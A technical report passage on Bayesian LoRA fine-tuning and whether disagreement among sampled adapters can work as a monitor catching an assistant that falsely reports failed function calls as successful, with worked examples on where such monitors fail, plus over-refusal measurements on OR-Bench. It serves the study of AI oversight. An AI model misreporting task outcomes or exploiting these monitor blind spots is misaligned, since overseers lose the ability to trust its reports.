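The table applies the formula to the simplified adapter. The success weight has a curvature of 0.1 per example and the error weight has none. Unless a row gives another value, N is 1,000 and both β and s² are 1.

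| Setting | Variance of success weight | Variance of error weight |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.0099 | 1 |
| N = 10,000 | 0.0010 | 1 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.0010 | 1 |
| s² = 4 | 0.0100 | 4 |
| β = 0 (no KL term) | 0 | Its starting value |

With ten times as many successful calls, the success weight's variance falls tenfold, but the error weight's doesn't change. This is because N appears only as a multiplier of h, which is zero for the error weight. β also cancels when h is zero, leaving only the prior variance s².

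In the last row, which has no KL term, any positive curvature drives a weight's variance to zero, while a weight with zero curvature keeps the variance the developer initialized it with. BLoB, for example, starts its noise close to zero, so without a KL term its error weight would look as certain as its success weight. Even a tiny β would eventually bring the error weight's variance to the prior's, but the pull is proportional to β, so a short training run may end first.

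Evidence that this happens in fine-tuned language models is indirect. BLoB's noise grows slowly under the KL term alone, which shows that it could happen. The closest observation comes from image models trained from scratch. In *VIKING*, Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025) plotted the variances that the IVON optimizer learned on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found them nearly identical for all weights. IVON's formula gives that result if the weight decay δ is much larger than the curvature of almost every weight, or if the curvature estimates barely moved during training. In both cases the variances carry little information about which weights the data constrained. In a small regression test with ten points on a sine curve, IVON fitted the points well, but the spread of its samples did not indicate where the model should be unsure.

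### How the prior sets the size of the warning

The same result holds for many weights at once in a linear model. Miani's doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), shows that if the prior has equal variance in every direction, the exact posterior keeps that variance in every direction that leaves the training outputs unchanged. The thesis illustrates this with a model that predicts y = θ₁x + θ₂ and has seen one data point, y = 1 at x = 1/3. Every pair of weights on the line θ₁ + 3θ₂ = 3 fits that point perfectly. If the observation has no noise, the variance of the prediction at any other x works out as

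s²(3x − 1)²/10.

This is zero at x = 1/3, 0.4s² at x = 1 and 6.4s² at x = 3. The data therefore determine where the uncertainty vanishes and how it grows with distance from that point, while the prior sets its overall size.

The prior standard deviation matters a great deal for a monitor with a fixed alarm threshold. In the earlier Laplace example, where it was 1, the honest report came out ahead in about 9% of draws. With the same transcripts, a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers this to 0.4%, and a standard deviation of 2 raises it to 25%. The chance that at least one of ten sampled adapters reports the failure is then 4%, 62% or 95% for standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2, respectively.

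Adapters with noise in both A and B are even more sensitive. Each entry of BA is a sum of r products, where r is the rank. If every entry of A and B has a prior standard deviation of σ, the sum has variance rσ⁴. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) shows that, to a second-order approximation, rank and σ affect the variance of the prior's predictions only through this quantity. Doubling σ therefore multiplies the variance by 16. Under LoRA's usual scaling, which divides the adapter's output by r, the prior precision must fall as 1/√r to keep the spread of predictions constant as the rank rises. Raising the rank from 8 to 32 without changing the prior halves the standard deviation of its predictions.

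The paper uses this relation to choose the prior before fine-tuning, without validation data. On RoBERTa-large, a text-encoding model, this prior gave better NLL and calibration than either a single adapter or a prior chosen by marginal likelihood. It was only competitive at detecting OOD inputs, where the test was to tell news articles from film-review sentences. A prior that suits such a test may not be wide enough to reveal a second rule for reporting failed calls.

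### Collapse to a point and collapse to the prior

Learned weight variance can collapse in two ways. In a collapse to a point, the variance shrinks to almost nothing and leaves an ordinary single model, so all samples agree and epistemic uncertainty is close to zero on every input. In a collapse to the prior, the approximate posterior stays at the prior and contains almost no information from the training data, so the samples disagree widely, even on familiar inputs.

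A developer is much more likely to notice a collapse to the prior than a collapse to a point. If the prior centres on the pretrained model, an adapter that has collapsed to it behaves like a noisy version of the pretrained model and loses the trained-in behaviour. A collapse to a point leaves accuracy intact, so ordinary tests would not reveal it. In the method of Lin and colleagues, the KL term penalises collapse to a point because it contains the negative logarithm of the noise scale, which grows without bound as the noise shrinks. The −ln v above has the same effect. Complete collapse to a point is therefore never the best solution while β is positive, but the variance can still become too small for ten samples to disagree.

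Both differ from what researchers usually call "posterior collapse", a term from work on variational autoencoders. In these models, an encoder turns each input into a distribution over a short code, and a decoder reconstructs the input from that code. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes posterior collapse as the code's distribution converging to the prior, after which the decoder reconstructs data without using information from the input. Each input has its own distribution over codes, while in Bayesian fine-tuning all inputs share one distribution over weights, so a fix for collapse in one may not work in the other.

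Parts of a network can also collapse in opposite ways. In "over-pruning", the weights leading out of a hidden unit concentrate at zero, so the weights leading into it can return to the prior without affecting the network's output. The same could happen in an adapter. If one column of B is zero, the matching row of A can vary as widely as the prior allows without changing any reply. A large average variance in A therefore doesn't prove that the samples will produce different replies.

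The best-known theorem about collapse to the prior concerns wide networks. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, study fully connected networks in which every weight has a standard bell curve as its prior and each hidden layer has M units. They prove that, as M grows, the predictions of the best mean-field posterior converge to those of the prior, whatever the training data. The argument has two steps:

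- Staying at the prior costs nothing in KL divergence, and the resulting misfit to the data has a limit that does not depend on width. The best posterior therefore never has a KL divergence above some constant, however wide the network.
- As the network widens, that fixed amount of divergence has to cover more and more independent weights. With one hidden layer, the average prediction can differ from the prior's by at most a constant times the KL divergence divided by √M, so quadrupling the width halves the largest possible difference.

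In an experiment with two observations, at −1 and +1, the average prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior's once the network had more than 1,000 hidden units. An exact posterior stays much closer to the data. Earlier work gave some reason to expect depth to help, since mean-field networks with two hidden layers can represent any pattern of means and variances if they are wide enough. Coker and colleagues accept that such distributions exist but prove that optimizing the training objective does not select them.

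The theorem requires an odd activation function, such as tanh, for which reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. Coker and colleagues give a counterexample for ReLU, which isn't odd, although they also show that ReLU networks can underfit. Their numerical bounds are too loose for networks of ordinary width. The theorem shows that optimizing the variational objective perfectly doesn't protect against collapse to the prior. It doesn't predict that Bayesian fine-tuning will collapse, because language models mostly use activations that aren't odd and an adapter adds to a network that already works.

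*On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (2022) traces the problem to invariances, which are changes to the weights that leave the model's outputs the same. In LoRA, for example, doubling B and halving A gives the same product. An exact posterior can spread along all these equivalent settings, but a mean-field approximation, which gives each weight an independent bell curve, can't. The paper shows that in linear regression with more weights than the data determine, the mean-field solution reverts to the prior as the number of dimensions grows.

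### What a mean-field posterior loses

The simplified adapter suited mean-field methods unusually well because each weight was either fully constrained or fully free. Training usually constrains combinations of weights. Consider a model with two weights, in which replies to familiar inputs depend on their sum and replies to unfamiliar inputs depend on their difference. The prior contributes a precision of 1 in every direction, and the training data add 100 along the direction of the sum. The exact precision is therefore 101 along the sum and 1 along the difference, which gives exact variances of 1/101 = 0.0099 and 1. For inputs of equal length, the model is about 100 times as uncertain about the unfamiliar one, and a monitor can use this difference as the warning it needs.

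Written in terms of the individual weights, the precision matrix is

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| **First weight** | 51 | 50 |
| **Second weight** | 50 | 51 |

The off-diagonal entries of 50 mean that the data constrain the two weights jointly. A mean-field posterior cannot represent this because it treats the weights as independent. Its best variance for each weight is one divided by the diagonal entry, or 1/51 = 0.0196. Since both weights have the same variance, the posterior is equally wide in every direction, and the familiar and unfamiliar inputs both get a variance of 0.0196. That is twice as large as it should be for the familiar input and 51 times too small for the unfamiliar one, so the variance no longer distinguishes the unfamiliar input from the familiar one.

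*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that this pattern is general in linear regression. Researchers had long known that mean-field methods underestimate the variance of the weights, but the paper shows that they overestimate the variance of predictions on inputs like the training data. Its main theorem assumes that the prior and noise level are correct and that all weights have the same prior variance. Under these assumptions, the mean-field predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is never smaller than the exact one. The paper also shows that the ratios of mean-field to exact variance along the principal directions of the exact posterior average exactly 1. In the two-weight case, the ratios are 1.98 and 0.02.

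More weights make the overestimate worse. Suppose the data still add a precision of 100 along a single direction, but that direction now depends equally on every weight in a larger model. The mean-field variance becomes 1/(1 + 100/P), where P is the number of weights. For inputs of length one:

| Number of weights | Exact variance, familiar input | Exact variance, unfamiliar input | Mean-field variance, either input |
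|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.0196 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1,024 | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.91 |

The model is too confident about the unfamiliar input when it has only two weights. With 1,024 weights, its variance on that input is nearly right, but the variance is almost as large on inputs whose outputs the data already determine, which is a mild form of collapse to the prior. At every size, the familiar and unfamiliar inputs get equal scores, so a monitor can't use the scores to tell them apart.

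A Laplace approximation with the full covariance matrix avoids this error. *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (2020) gives its covariance as the inverse of the full matrix of curvatures, including the prior's. In linear regression, this is the exact posterior covariance, so the method recovers 0.0099 and 1. The Kronecker-factored version that Laplace-LoRA uses keeps only part of the correlation, so it lies in between.

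In the two-weight case, an ensemble's variance depends on where its members start. Gradient descent moves each member along the data direction until it fits the data, and never perpendicular to that direction. If all members start from the same weights, the perpendicular variance is therefore zero. If their starting weights are drawn from the prior, they keep their initial variance of 1 in the perpendicular direction and end with almost none along the data direction, which is close to the exact answer. Weight decay gradually removes the perpendicular variance by pulling every member towards the same point.

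The members of a LoRA ensemble start from different random values of A. In a single linear layer, one gradient step on a familiar input also changes the output for an orthogonal input of the same length. Across seeds, this change averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 1/√r of the average change on the familiar input, or 35% at rank 8. Random starts therefore produce some disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, but its size depends on the rank and on how far training has moved the adapter, and there is no reason to expect it to match the real uncertainty.

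### Evidence from models beyond linear regression

The mean-field theorems concern models whose output is linear in the weights. Odgers and colleagues first extended the experiments to curves by fitting a weighted sum of fixed bell-shaped functions, which can fit complicated curves but is still linear in its weights. Increasing the number of functions from 16 to 1,024 hardly changed the exact posterior. The mean-field posterior was close to the exact one with 16 functions, but far too uncertain around the training data with 1,024.

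They then trained two small neural networks with IVON on points from a sine curve. Each network had two hidden layers, with 16 units per layer in the smaller network and 512 in the larger, and both fitted the data reasonably well. The larger one had much wider uncertainty bands where it had seen data, as the theory predicts. Odgers and colleagues call this preliminary. They also note that the loss of a trained deep network is typically sharp in a few directions and nearly flat in most, which is the situation where their linear model does worst.

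An experiment by Cong and colleagues on a fine-tuned language model, Llama-3.2-3B, is consistent with this. They applied two versions of Laplace, diagonal and Kronecker-factored, to the same kind of adapter. The diagonal version ignores all correlation between weights, so its variances are one divided by the diagonal entries of the precision matrix, as in the two-weight example. Across six question-answering datasets, the diagonal version averaged 76.4% accuracy and an ECE of 19.9 percentage points, while the Kronecker-factored version averaged 79.2% accuracy and an ECE of 8.2 points.

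ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but a model's accuracy limits how much of its ECE can come from overconfidence. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, diagonal Laplace had an accuracy of 80.5% and an ECE of 34.5 points. Overconfidence can account for at most 19.5 of those points, the gap between its accuracy and 100% confidence. At least 15 points must therefore come from underconfidence on questions from the same source as the training data. This underconfidence fits the theorem, although the choice of prior precision could also contribute to it. The experiment didn't test whether the scores identify errors.

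VIKING, a method by Fadel and colleagues, keeps the distinction that mean-field posteriors lose. It splits the weight space into directions that change the training loss and directions that don't, and learns one variance for each group. Two variances describe a whole network only crudely, but they let VIKING give a small variance to familiar inputs and a large one to unfamiliar inputs, even when no single weight can change without affecting the training loss. The OOD detection results are good but uneven. For a classifier trained on pictures of clothing and tested on detecting handwritten digits, VIKING reached an AUROC of 0.898, against 0.801 for IVON and 0.728 for an ordinary network. For one trained on digits and tested on letters, IVON was slightly ahead, at 0.918 to 0.913.

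VIKING has to find the flat directions again as the weights change, which adds several backward passes to each training step. The largest model that Fadel and colleagues trained had 21.7 million weights, several times as many as a rank-8 adapter for Llama 2 7B, so VIKING can handle the number of trainable weights in such an adapter. But each extra pass would have to go through the whole language model.

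### Unfamiliar inputs with familiar representations

Even an exact posterior over the weights can fail to flag an unfamiliar input if the model represents it the same way as a familiar one, a problem called feature collapse. It is easiest to see in a model that puts a distribution only on its last layer. The earlier layers turn an input x into a list of numbers φ(x), its features, and the variance of each output score is φ(x)ᵀSφ(x), where S is the covariance of the last layer's weights. Two inputs with the same features therefore get the same variance, whatever S is. If fine-tuning leads such a safety classifier to represent every function call as "call completed", a failed call will get the same variance as a successful one.

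Xiang, Li and Lu (2026), in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, argue that ordinary LoRA encourages this. They report that its stable rank, which measures how many directions an adapter effectively uses, often approaches 1, so most of its available directions contribute little. Stable rank is the sum of the squares of the adapter's strengths in each direction, divided by the largest square. For example, a rank-8 adapter with one direction of strength 10 and seven of strength 1 has a stable rank of 107/100, or 1.07.

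Their remedy keeps the adapter's input and output directions perpendicular throughout training, which prevents them from merging. They combine this with a last layer with a full covariance matrix for each class. A prediction then needs only one pass through the language model, followed by many draws of the last layer, which take little compute.

But a low stable rank does not necessarily cause feature collapse. The adapter's change is added to pretrained weights that may already separate successful calls from failed ones, and a change in one direction can leave that separation intact. Methods such as BLoB also add noise inside the network, so they can detect differences that later layers would erase. When the remedy works, it makes the score respond to distance from the training data. This helps detect unfamiliar inputs in general, including the many that the model would handle correctly.

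### Changing the temperature

The simplest proposed correction is to rescale the posterior after training by raising it to the power 1/T and normalizing it. This makes the posterior narrower when the temperature T is below 1 (a cold posterior) and wider when T is above 1 (a warm one). For a bell curve, it multiplies every variance by T. Researchers have often found that cold posteriors predict better, which is puzzling if the original posterior is supposed to be correct. Proposed explanations include badly chosen priors and data augmentation. Odgers and colleagues also propose that cooling compensates for the excess variance of mean-field methods on familiar inputs.

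In the two-weight case, a temperature of 0.505 makes the variance exactly right on the familiar input, but the unfamiliar input needs a temperature of 51, so no single temperature corrects both. Odgers and colleagues found the same conflict on standard regression datasets, using 500 basis functions and 15 random splits of each dataset. The temperature that best matched the exact posterior was below 1 on the training data and on new ID data. It was always higher on OOD data, and often above 1. Choosing the right temperature for an input would therefore require already knowing whether the input was unfamiliar.

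Temperature also can't restore a lost ranking. In linear regression it multiplies every predictive variance by the same number, so inputs with equal scores keep equal scores and AUROC stays the same. The effect is less simple in a classifier, because large changes in the output scores don't change the probabilities proportionally, but temperature still adds no information about which weights the data constrained.

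Lowering β has a different effect from lowering T, although researchers use both to sharpen a posterior. In the table for a single weight, setting β to 0.1 reduced the success weight's variance tenfold and left the error weight's at 1, whereas a temperature of 0.1 would reduce both tenfold. The smaller β is better for a monitor because it reduces noise on familiar inputs without weakening the warning, provided training runs long enough for the error weight to reach the prior's variance. Raising λ in IVON-LoRA while keeping the weight decay fixed acts like lowering the temperature.

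### Asking for more variance where the data are silent

Other remedies change the training objective. de Mathelin, Deheeger and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization*, argue that standard methods search too small a region of the weight space. Weight decay, small initial weights and priors centred on zero all exclude large weights that would fit the training data equally well and might behave differently elsewhere. Developers also tend to tune these methods by NLL on validation data from the training distribution. Two methods can have almost the same NLL there and very different uncertainty outside it, so this tuning can't identify the better one. In a two-class example with crescent-shaped clusters, both an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout produced only boundaries that split the plane roughly in half, and showed no uncertainty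 in two large areas without data.

Their alternative drops the prior and rewards the entropy of the weight distribution directly. For a bell-curve weight with average loss curvature h and an entropy reward of strength τ, the best variance minimizes ½hv − ½τ ln v, which gives

v = τ/h.

Weights that the data constrain tightly still get little noise. But as h approaches zero, the variance grows without limit, whereas a prior would have stopped it at s². The variance of the error weight would therefore keep growing for as long as training continued. TFB, the method of Shi and colleagues, relies on the same reasoning but uses a single noise level, so it can't increase the error weight's variance separately.

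De Mathelin and colleagues report that their method was among the top three in every configuration of an OOD detection benchmark with more than 30 competitors. This is strong evidence that the method detects novelty. How quickly its uncertainty rises outside the training data still depends on an assumption the developer makes about limits on the weights. Uncertainty rises almost at once if the weights are unlimited, and more gradually if they are clipped. An assistant whose uncertainty rose at every new phrasing would produce too many false alarms to be useful. The method also assumes that some setting of the weights is close to the right answer.

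Rudner, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable*, keep a prior but build it from predictions instead of weight sizes. Their prior gives high probability to weights that make the model uncertain on a chosen set of inputs that differ meaningfully from the training data. This directly addresses the problem with s², which describes the size of weights and only indirectly the model's behaviour. Variational training then searches for weights that fit the training examples and remain uncertain on the chosen inputs. They report significantly better calibration and detection of shifts in meaning on image and text classification tasks, as well as improved selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer when it is unsure.

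Choosing the inputs is difficult. De Mathelin and colleagues note that methods which enforce disagreement on artificial OOD examples may not generalize to other kinds of OOD data, and a prior built from a chosen set could have the same weakness. If the set contains failed function calls, the developer has already thought of them and could write honest replies to train on instead. The prior is more useful where developers can collect unusual inputs, such as tool outputs in a format no one has reviewed, but can't say what the right reply would be. It might also raise uncertainty on failed calls missing from the set, depending on how the network generalizes from the inputs in it.

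## Theory of when disagreement between models tracks their errors

If the error weight varies enough, sampled adapters will disagree about failed calls. A useful monitor also needs them to disagree more when the replies are wrong than when the replies are right. A calibrated ensemble does this, but calibration is least reliable on inputs unlike the training data.

### The disagreement theorem

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (2021), Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues trained image classifiers on the same data with different random seeds. Two such classifiers gave different labels to new images about as often as each was wrong. With 10,000 training photographs from CIFAR-10 and different initial weights, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%. Measuring disagreement doesn't require correct labels, so a developer could use it to estimate an error rate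 from unlabelled data.

Jiang and colleagues proved that the disagreement rate and the error rate are equal on average if the ensemble is calibrated. In the theorem, each member gives a single answer, and the ensemble's confidence in an answer is the share of members that give it. The ensemble is calibrated if answers given by a share q of members are right a share q of the time. This has to hold for unpopular answers as well as the most popular one.

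On inputs where 80% of members answer A and 20% answer B, two members drawn at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the ensemble is calibrated, A is right on 80% of these inputs, where a random member errs with probability 0.2, and B is right on the rest, where a random member errs with probability 0.8. The expected error is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 0.32. The two match because, under calibration, the correct answer has the same distribution as a random member's answer, so a member is as likely to be wrong as to disagree with another member.

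Without calibration, the two can come apart completely:

| Members answering A | How often A is right | Expected disagreement | Expected error of one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 100% | Never | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the to-do list assistant whose adapters all report success on a failed call.

Jiang and colleagues also show that the gap between disagreement and error is at most a calibration error summed over all the answers. In the second row, this bound is 0.3 for A plus 0.3 for B, or 0.6, while the actual gap is 0.18. The bound was also loose in their experiments.

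Average disagreement can equal average error even when disagreement doesn't identify the inputs that the ensemble gets wrong. Suppose that on 500 of 1,000 inputs, 80% of ensemble members give the right answer. On the other 500, all members agree, and they are wrong on 60. Average disagreement and average error are both 0.16. But the majority vote fails only on those 60 inputs, where disagreement is zero, so disagreement detects its failures with an AUROC of 0.23, much worse than chance. This ensemble isn't calibrated, because a calibrated ensemble's unanimous answers would always be right. A monitor therefore needs something closer to calibration than equal averages.

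### When calibration is the thing in doubt

The theorem doesn't restrict where the test inputs come from, so it covers OOD inputs whenever the ensemble is calibrated on them. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this makes the approach circular, because checking calibration on new inputs requires correct labels, and a developer who has labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper.

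In their own experiments under shift, they trained each classifier on photographs, art, cartoons or sketches of the same seven kinds of object, then tested it on the other styles. For pretrained classifiers, disagreement roughly matched error except when the shift was from photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches or sketches to photographs. The disagreement rate alone would not have identified those three exceptions.

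Kirsch and Gal trained 25 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10's test images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures. Calibration got worse on both as they included inputs on which the classifiers disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. The theorem requires calibration, so this assumption is weakest on the inputs that a monitor would flag. The error rate still rose almost linearly with disagreement in these tests, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

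The theorem still holds when its conditions are met, which leaves it one practical use. A developer who labels a sample of deployment inputs can measure the average error without the theorem, and can also check whether errors become more common as disagreement rises. If they do, the disagreement score can help find failures among unlabelled inputs of the same kind. This does not help with the first failed call after release if nobody thought to collect failed calls beforehand.

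Kirsch and Gal also point out that the theorem holds for a single calibrated model if one draws two answers from its output probabilities. The disagreement rate therefore measures total uncertainty, not just the epistemic part. In the earlier example, five models each refuse with probability 0.59, while another five split between 0.95 and 0.05. If two models chosen at random from either group each write a reply, one refuses and the other complies about 48% of the time, although only the divided group has epistemic uncertainty. So for Bayesian fine-tuning, the theorem gives no reason to expect epistemic uncertainty to predict errors better than the entropy of the averaged prediction.

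*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) replaces the calibration assumption with the assumption that accuracy follows the same line as agreement between models. It fits that line to how often pairs of fine-tuned models agree on familiar data and on shifted data. If the assumption holds, a developer can use the line to convert a model's accuracy on familiar data into an estimate for shifted data, without labelling any shifted data. On four shifted image collections, using raw agreement as the estimate gave average errors of 17 to 32%, while one version of the fitted line gave 2 to 15%. Question-answering models fine-tuned from different base models followed the same pattern. But the method estimates a model's accuracy over a whole dataset, and a monitor has to judge single replies.

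### An accurate posterior under covariate shift

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) gives reasons to doubt that a more accurate posterior would improve calibration and so make disagreement between models more informative. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to each input stays the same. The failed function call is an example, since the assistant should report the result truthfully whether or not the call succeeds.

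The evidence comes from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method meant to follow the posterior far more closely than the approximations used in fine-tuning. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, an average over its samples beat a conventionally trained network by over 5%. On heavily pixelated versions of these images, the average was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for the conventional network.

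Izmailov and colleagues trace such failures to weights that the training data don't constrain. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black (zero). The weights attached to these pixels never affect a training prediction, so they keep their prior distribution, as the error weight does. Suppose the prior standard deviation is 1 and noise lights up 100 of these pixels at an intensity of 0.5. Each posterior sample then adds a random amount, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5²) = 5, to every neuron in the first layer. A conventionally trained network ignores the pixels because weight decay has pulled their weights to zero.

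The same thing happens along any direction in which the training inputs never vary, and similar reasoning applies to later layers. But an adapter's prior is usually centred on the pretrained model, so a sample behaves like that model plus noise, and the damage may be smaller than in a network trained from scratch.

An ensemble of conventionally trained networks avoids the problem because training pulls the unused weights towards zero in every member. When Izmailov and colleagues changed the brightness of the digits or added fog, the accuracy of one Bayesian convolutional network fell to that of random guessing, while an ensemble of ten conventionally trained networks stayed above 90%.

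The ensemble's robustness can make it less useful for a monitor, because if every member ignores the unfamiliar feature, that feature won't make them disagree. Posterior samples will disagree, but this makes their averaged answer worse. A developer could avoid this problem by answering with the original adapter and using the samples only to raise alarms. The alarms would still fail to separate errors from correct answers, because random weights react to a lit corner pixel whether or not the digit is legible. If the samples disagreed on every heavily pixelated image, 69% of the alarms would be for images that the conventional network labelled correctly.

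Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with very little variance in directions where the training inputs don't vary. It made their Bayesian networks much more robust, and competitive with ensembles. But it would also remove most of the variance in the error weight that a monitor relies on, so monitoring requires a wider prior in those directions than averaging does. A model that is linear in its weights avoids part of this conflict, because its average prediction equals that of the single best-fitting model. Laplace-LoRA has this advantage because its linearization keeps the average scores at the trained adapter's values, however wide the noise becomes.

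Critics of the Monte Carlo experiments doubt that the sampler adequately covered the posterior, because chains with different starting points did not fully mix in weight space. Poor coverage could account for some of the lost accuracy, but it doesn't affect the argument about corner pixels, which follows from Bayes' rule if the prior treats the weights on those pixels as independent of the rest.

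### When no single model fits

Covariate shift causes problems because the posterior stays wide where the data provide no information. Under misspecification, the posterior can instead become narrow around a poor model. A set of models is misspecified if no setting of the weights reproduces the process that generated the data. The posterior then concentrates around the best approximation to that process, and more data only narrows it further.

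Cordero-Encinar, Tyukin and Duncan (2026), in *Soft Specialists*, illustrate this with three models and two observations:

| Model | Probability of first observation | Probability of second observation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| First specialist | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| Second specialist | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 |

With equal priors, the posterior odds for the generalist over either specialist are 10 to 1. With ten copies of each observation, they are 10 billion to 1. But an equal mixture of the specialists would give each observation a probability of 0.455, compared with the generalist's 0.3. The posterior still puts most of its weight on the generalist because it weights each model by how well that model alone explains all the data. Unlike the errors of mean-field methods, this problem occurs even when the posterior is exact.

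Cordero-Encinar and colleagues therefore change what training optimizes. For a distribution Q over weights, their α-Rényi objective charges each example

−(1/α) ln E_Q[p(y | x, θ)^α],

and adds a multiple of the KL divergence from the prior. As α approaches zero, this becomes the data-fit term of ordinary variational training, which averages the penalties of the individual models. At α = 1 it is the penalty on the averaged prediction, so a model that does badly on an example costs little if another does well. Values in between mix the two aims.

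In the example, each specialist gets more weight than the generalist when 0.9^α + 0.01^α exceeds 2 × 0.3^α, which happens when α is above about 0.56. At α = 0.5 the two sides are 1.05 and 1.10, so the generalist gets more weight. At α = 1 they are 0.91 and 0.60, so each specialist does.

In practice Q is a handful of LoRA adapters trained together. Each adapter's gradient from an example is multiplied by a share proportional to p^α, where p is the probability the adapter assigns to the target answer. When α is above 0, each adapter therefore learns most from the examples it already handles better than the others do. If two adapters assign the target 0.9 and 0.1, their shares are equal at α = 0, 75% and 25% at α = 0.5, and 90% and 10% at α = 1. Small advantages compound over a long reply, so an adapter that is better by 0.05 nats per token over 100 tokens gets a 99% share at α = 1 and 92%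 at α = 0.5.

### When the objective favours spread

Whether a small spread pays off depends on two properties of the loss. For one weight, let V be the average curvature of the loss and J the average squared slope. Adding a small variance v to the weight changes the average loss by approximately

½(V − αJ)v.

The V term is the increase in loss that noise usually causes. The J term lowers the loss, because with several slightly different models, some will fit each example better than the original did. Spread lowers the loss overall when α is greater than V/J.

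If the model is correctly specified, V equals J at the true weights and the threshold is 1. Misspecification can make J larger than V, which lowers the threshold. With more than one weight, V and J are matrices, and spread helps in any direction where V − αJ is negative. The curvature of the prior adds to V, which makes spread harder to achieve.

Cordero-Encinar and colleagues work this out for points with x between −1 and 1. Where x is negative, the points follow a straight line with noise variance σ². Where x is positive, a share ε of them follow a line whose slope differs by a. The model assumes the same noise everywhere, so it can't represent the extra scatter on the right. Spread becomes favourable at

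α = 5σ² / (5σ² + 3ε(1 − ε)a²).

With σ = 1, ε = 0.2 and a = 5, this is 5/17, or about 0.29. Above that value, the objective spreads out the weight that changes the slope for positive x.

### Experiments with specialist adapters

Cordero-Encinar and colleagues tested the method on three small language models (Phi-3-mini, Qwen2-1.5B and Nemotron-3-8B), comparing α = 0 with α = 0.8. The α = 0 baseline is in effect an ordinary ensemble trained on shared batches, because the adapters don't influence one another.

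The first experiment trained eight adapters per model on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and evaluated them on the rest. The adapters performed similarly at α = 0 but specialized at α = 0.8, mainly by improving on questions that the base model had answered wrongly. This shows that the objective produces different models, but it doesn't test whether their disagreement identifies wrong answers.

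The second experiment measured refusals in ten adapters per model, trained on general preference data, in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse reply. The test prompts came from OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusal. Each adapter wrote 12 replies to every test prompt, and a language model judged which ones were refusals. The table gives the mean refusal rate, with the variance between adapters in brackets.

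| Model | α | Ordinary prompts | Hard borderline prompts | Malicious prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0 | 0.029 (0.006) | 0.232 (0.054) | 0.662 (0.050) |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.8 | 0.024 (0.005) | 0.297 (0.118) | 0.653 (0.052) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0 | 0.004 (0.0003) | 0.142 (0.045) | 0.281 (0.020) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.8 | 0.003 (0.0001) | 0.189 (0.096) | 0.256 (0.022) |
| Nemotron-3-8B | 0 | 0.005 (0.00001) | 0.446 (0.060) | 0.678 (0.047) |
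| Nemotron-3-8B | 0.8 | 0.003 (0.00001) | 0.485 (0.141) | 0.719 (0.046) |

On the hard prompts, the variance more than doubled in all three models. Higher refusal rates explain little of this, because the variance can't exceed m(1 − m) for a mean of m, and for Phi-3-mini that limit rose only from 0.18 to 0.21. The method works as intended on borderline requests, where a reviewer might well want to see disagreement.

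The results on malicious prompts are less encouraging. At α = 0.8, Qwen2-1.5B failed to refuse about 74% of the time, but the variance between its adapters was only 0.022. Even that may overstate their differences, because with 12 replies per adapter, chance alone could produce a variance of up to 0.26 × 0.74 / 12 = 0.016 between identical adapters. The adapters mostly failed together, and raising α made almost no difference.

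### Conflict in the data and novelty at deployment

Cordero-Encinar and colleagues describe this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, but it comes from conflict in the training data, not from novelty at deployment. For instance, the error weight affects no training example, so its V and J are both zero, and the data term neither favours nor penalizes spreading it at any α. Only the KL term could keep it spread out. In the experiments, a form of weight decay replaced that term, so any variety in the error weight has to be left over from the random starting weights.

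In the two-slope example, if the slope weight for positive x has variance s², the epistemic variance of the prediction is s²x² for positive x and zero for negative x. The variance is therefore s² at x = 1, which is inside the training range, and zero at x = −3, which is far outside it, so a monitor using this score would flag the first input and pass the second.

Conflict also has to be resolved differently from ordinary epistemic uncertainty. If annotators disagree about borderline requests, more labels from the same annotators will reproduce the disagreement, so the developer has to decide which policy is right.

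Disagreement between models can track their errors when the training data contain some examples of the alternative behaviour. Suppose a few transcripts include failed calls, some reported honestly and some falsely. A single adapter might learn a compromise, while a high α could let one adapter specialize in honest reports and another in false ones. The adapters would then disagree when a call failed after release. If the training data contained only successful calls, the objective would not push the adapters to differ in how they report failures.

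### Would a full posterior add much to a modest ensemble?

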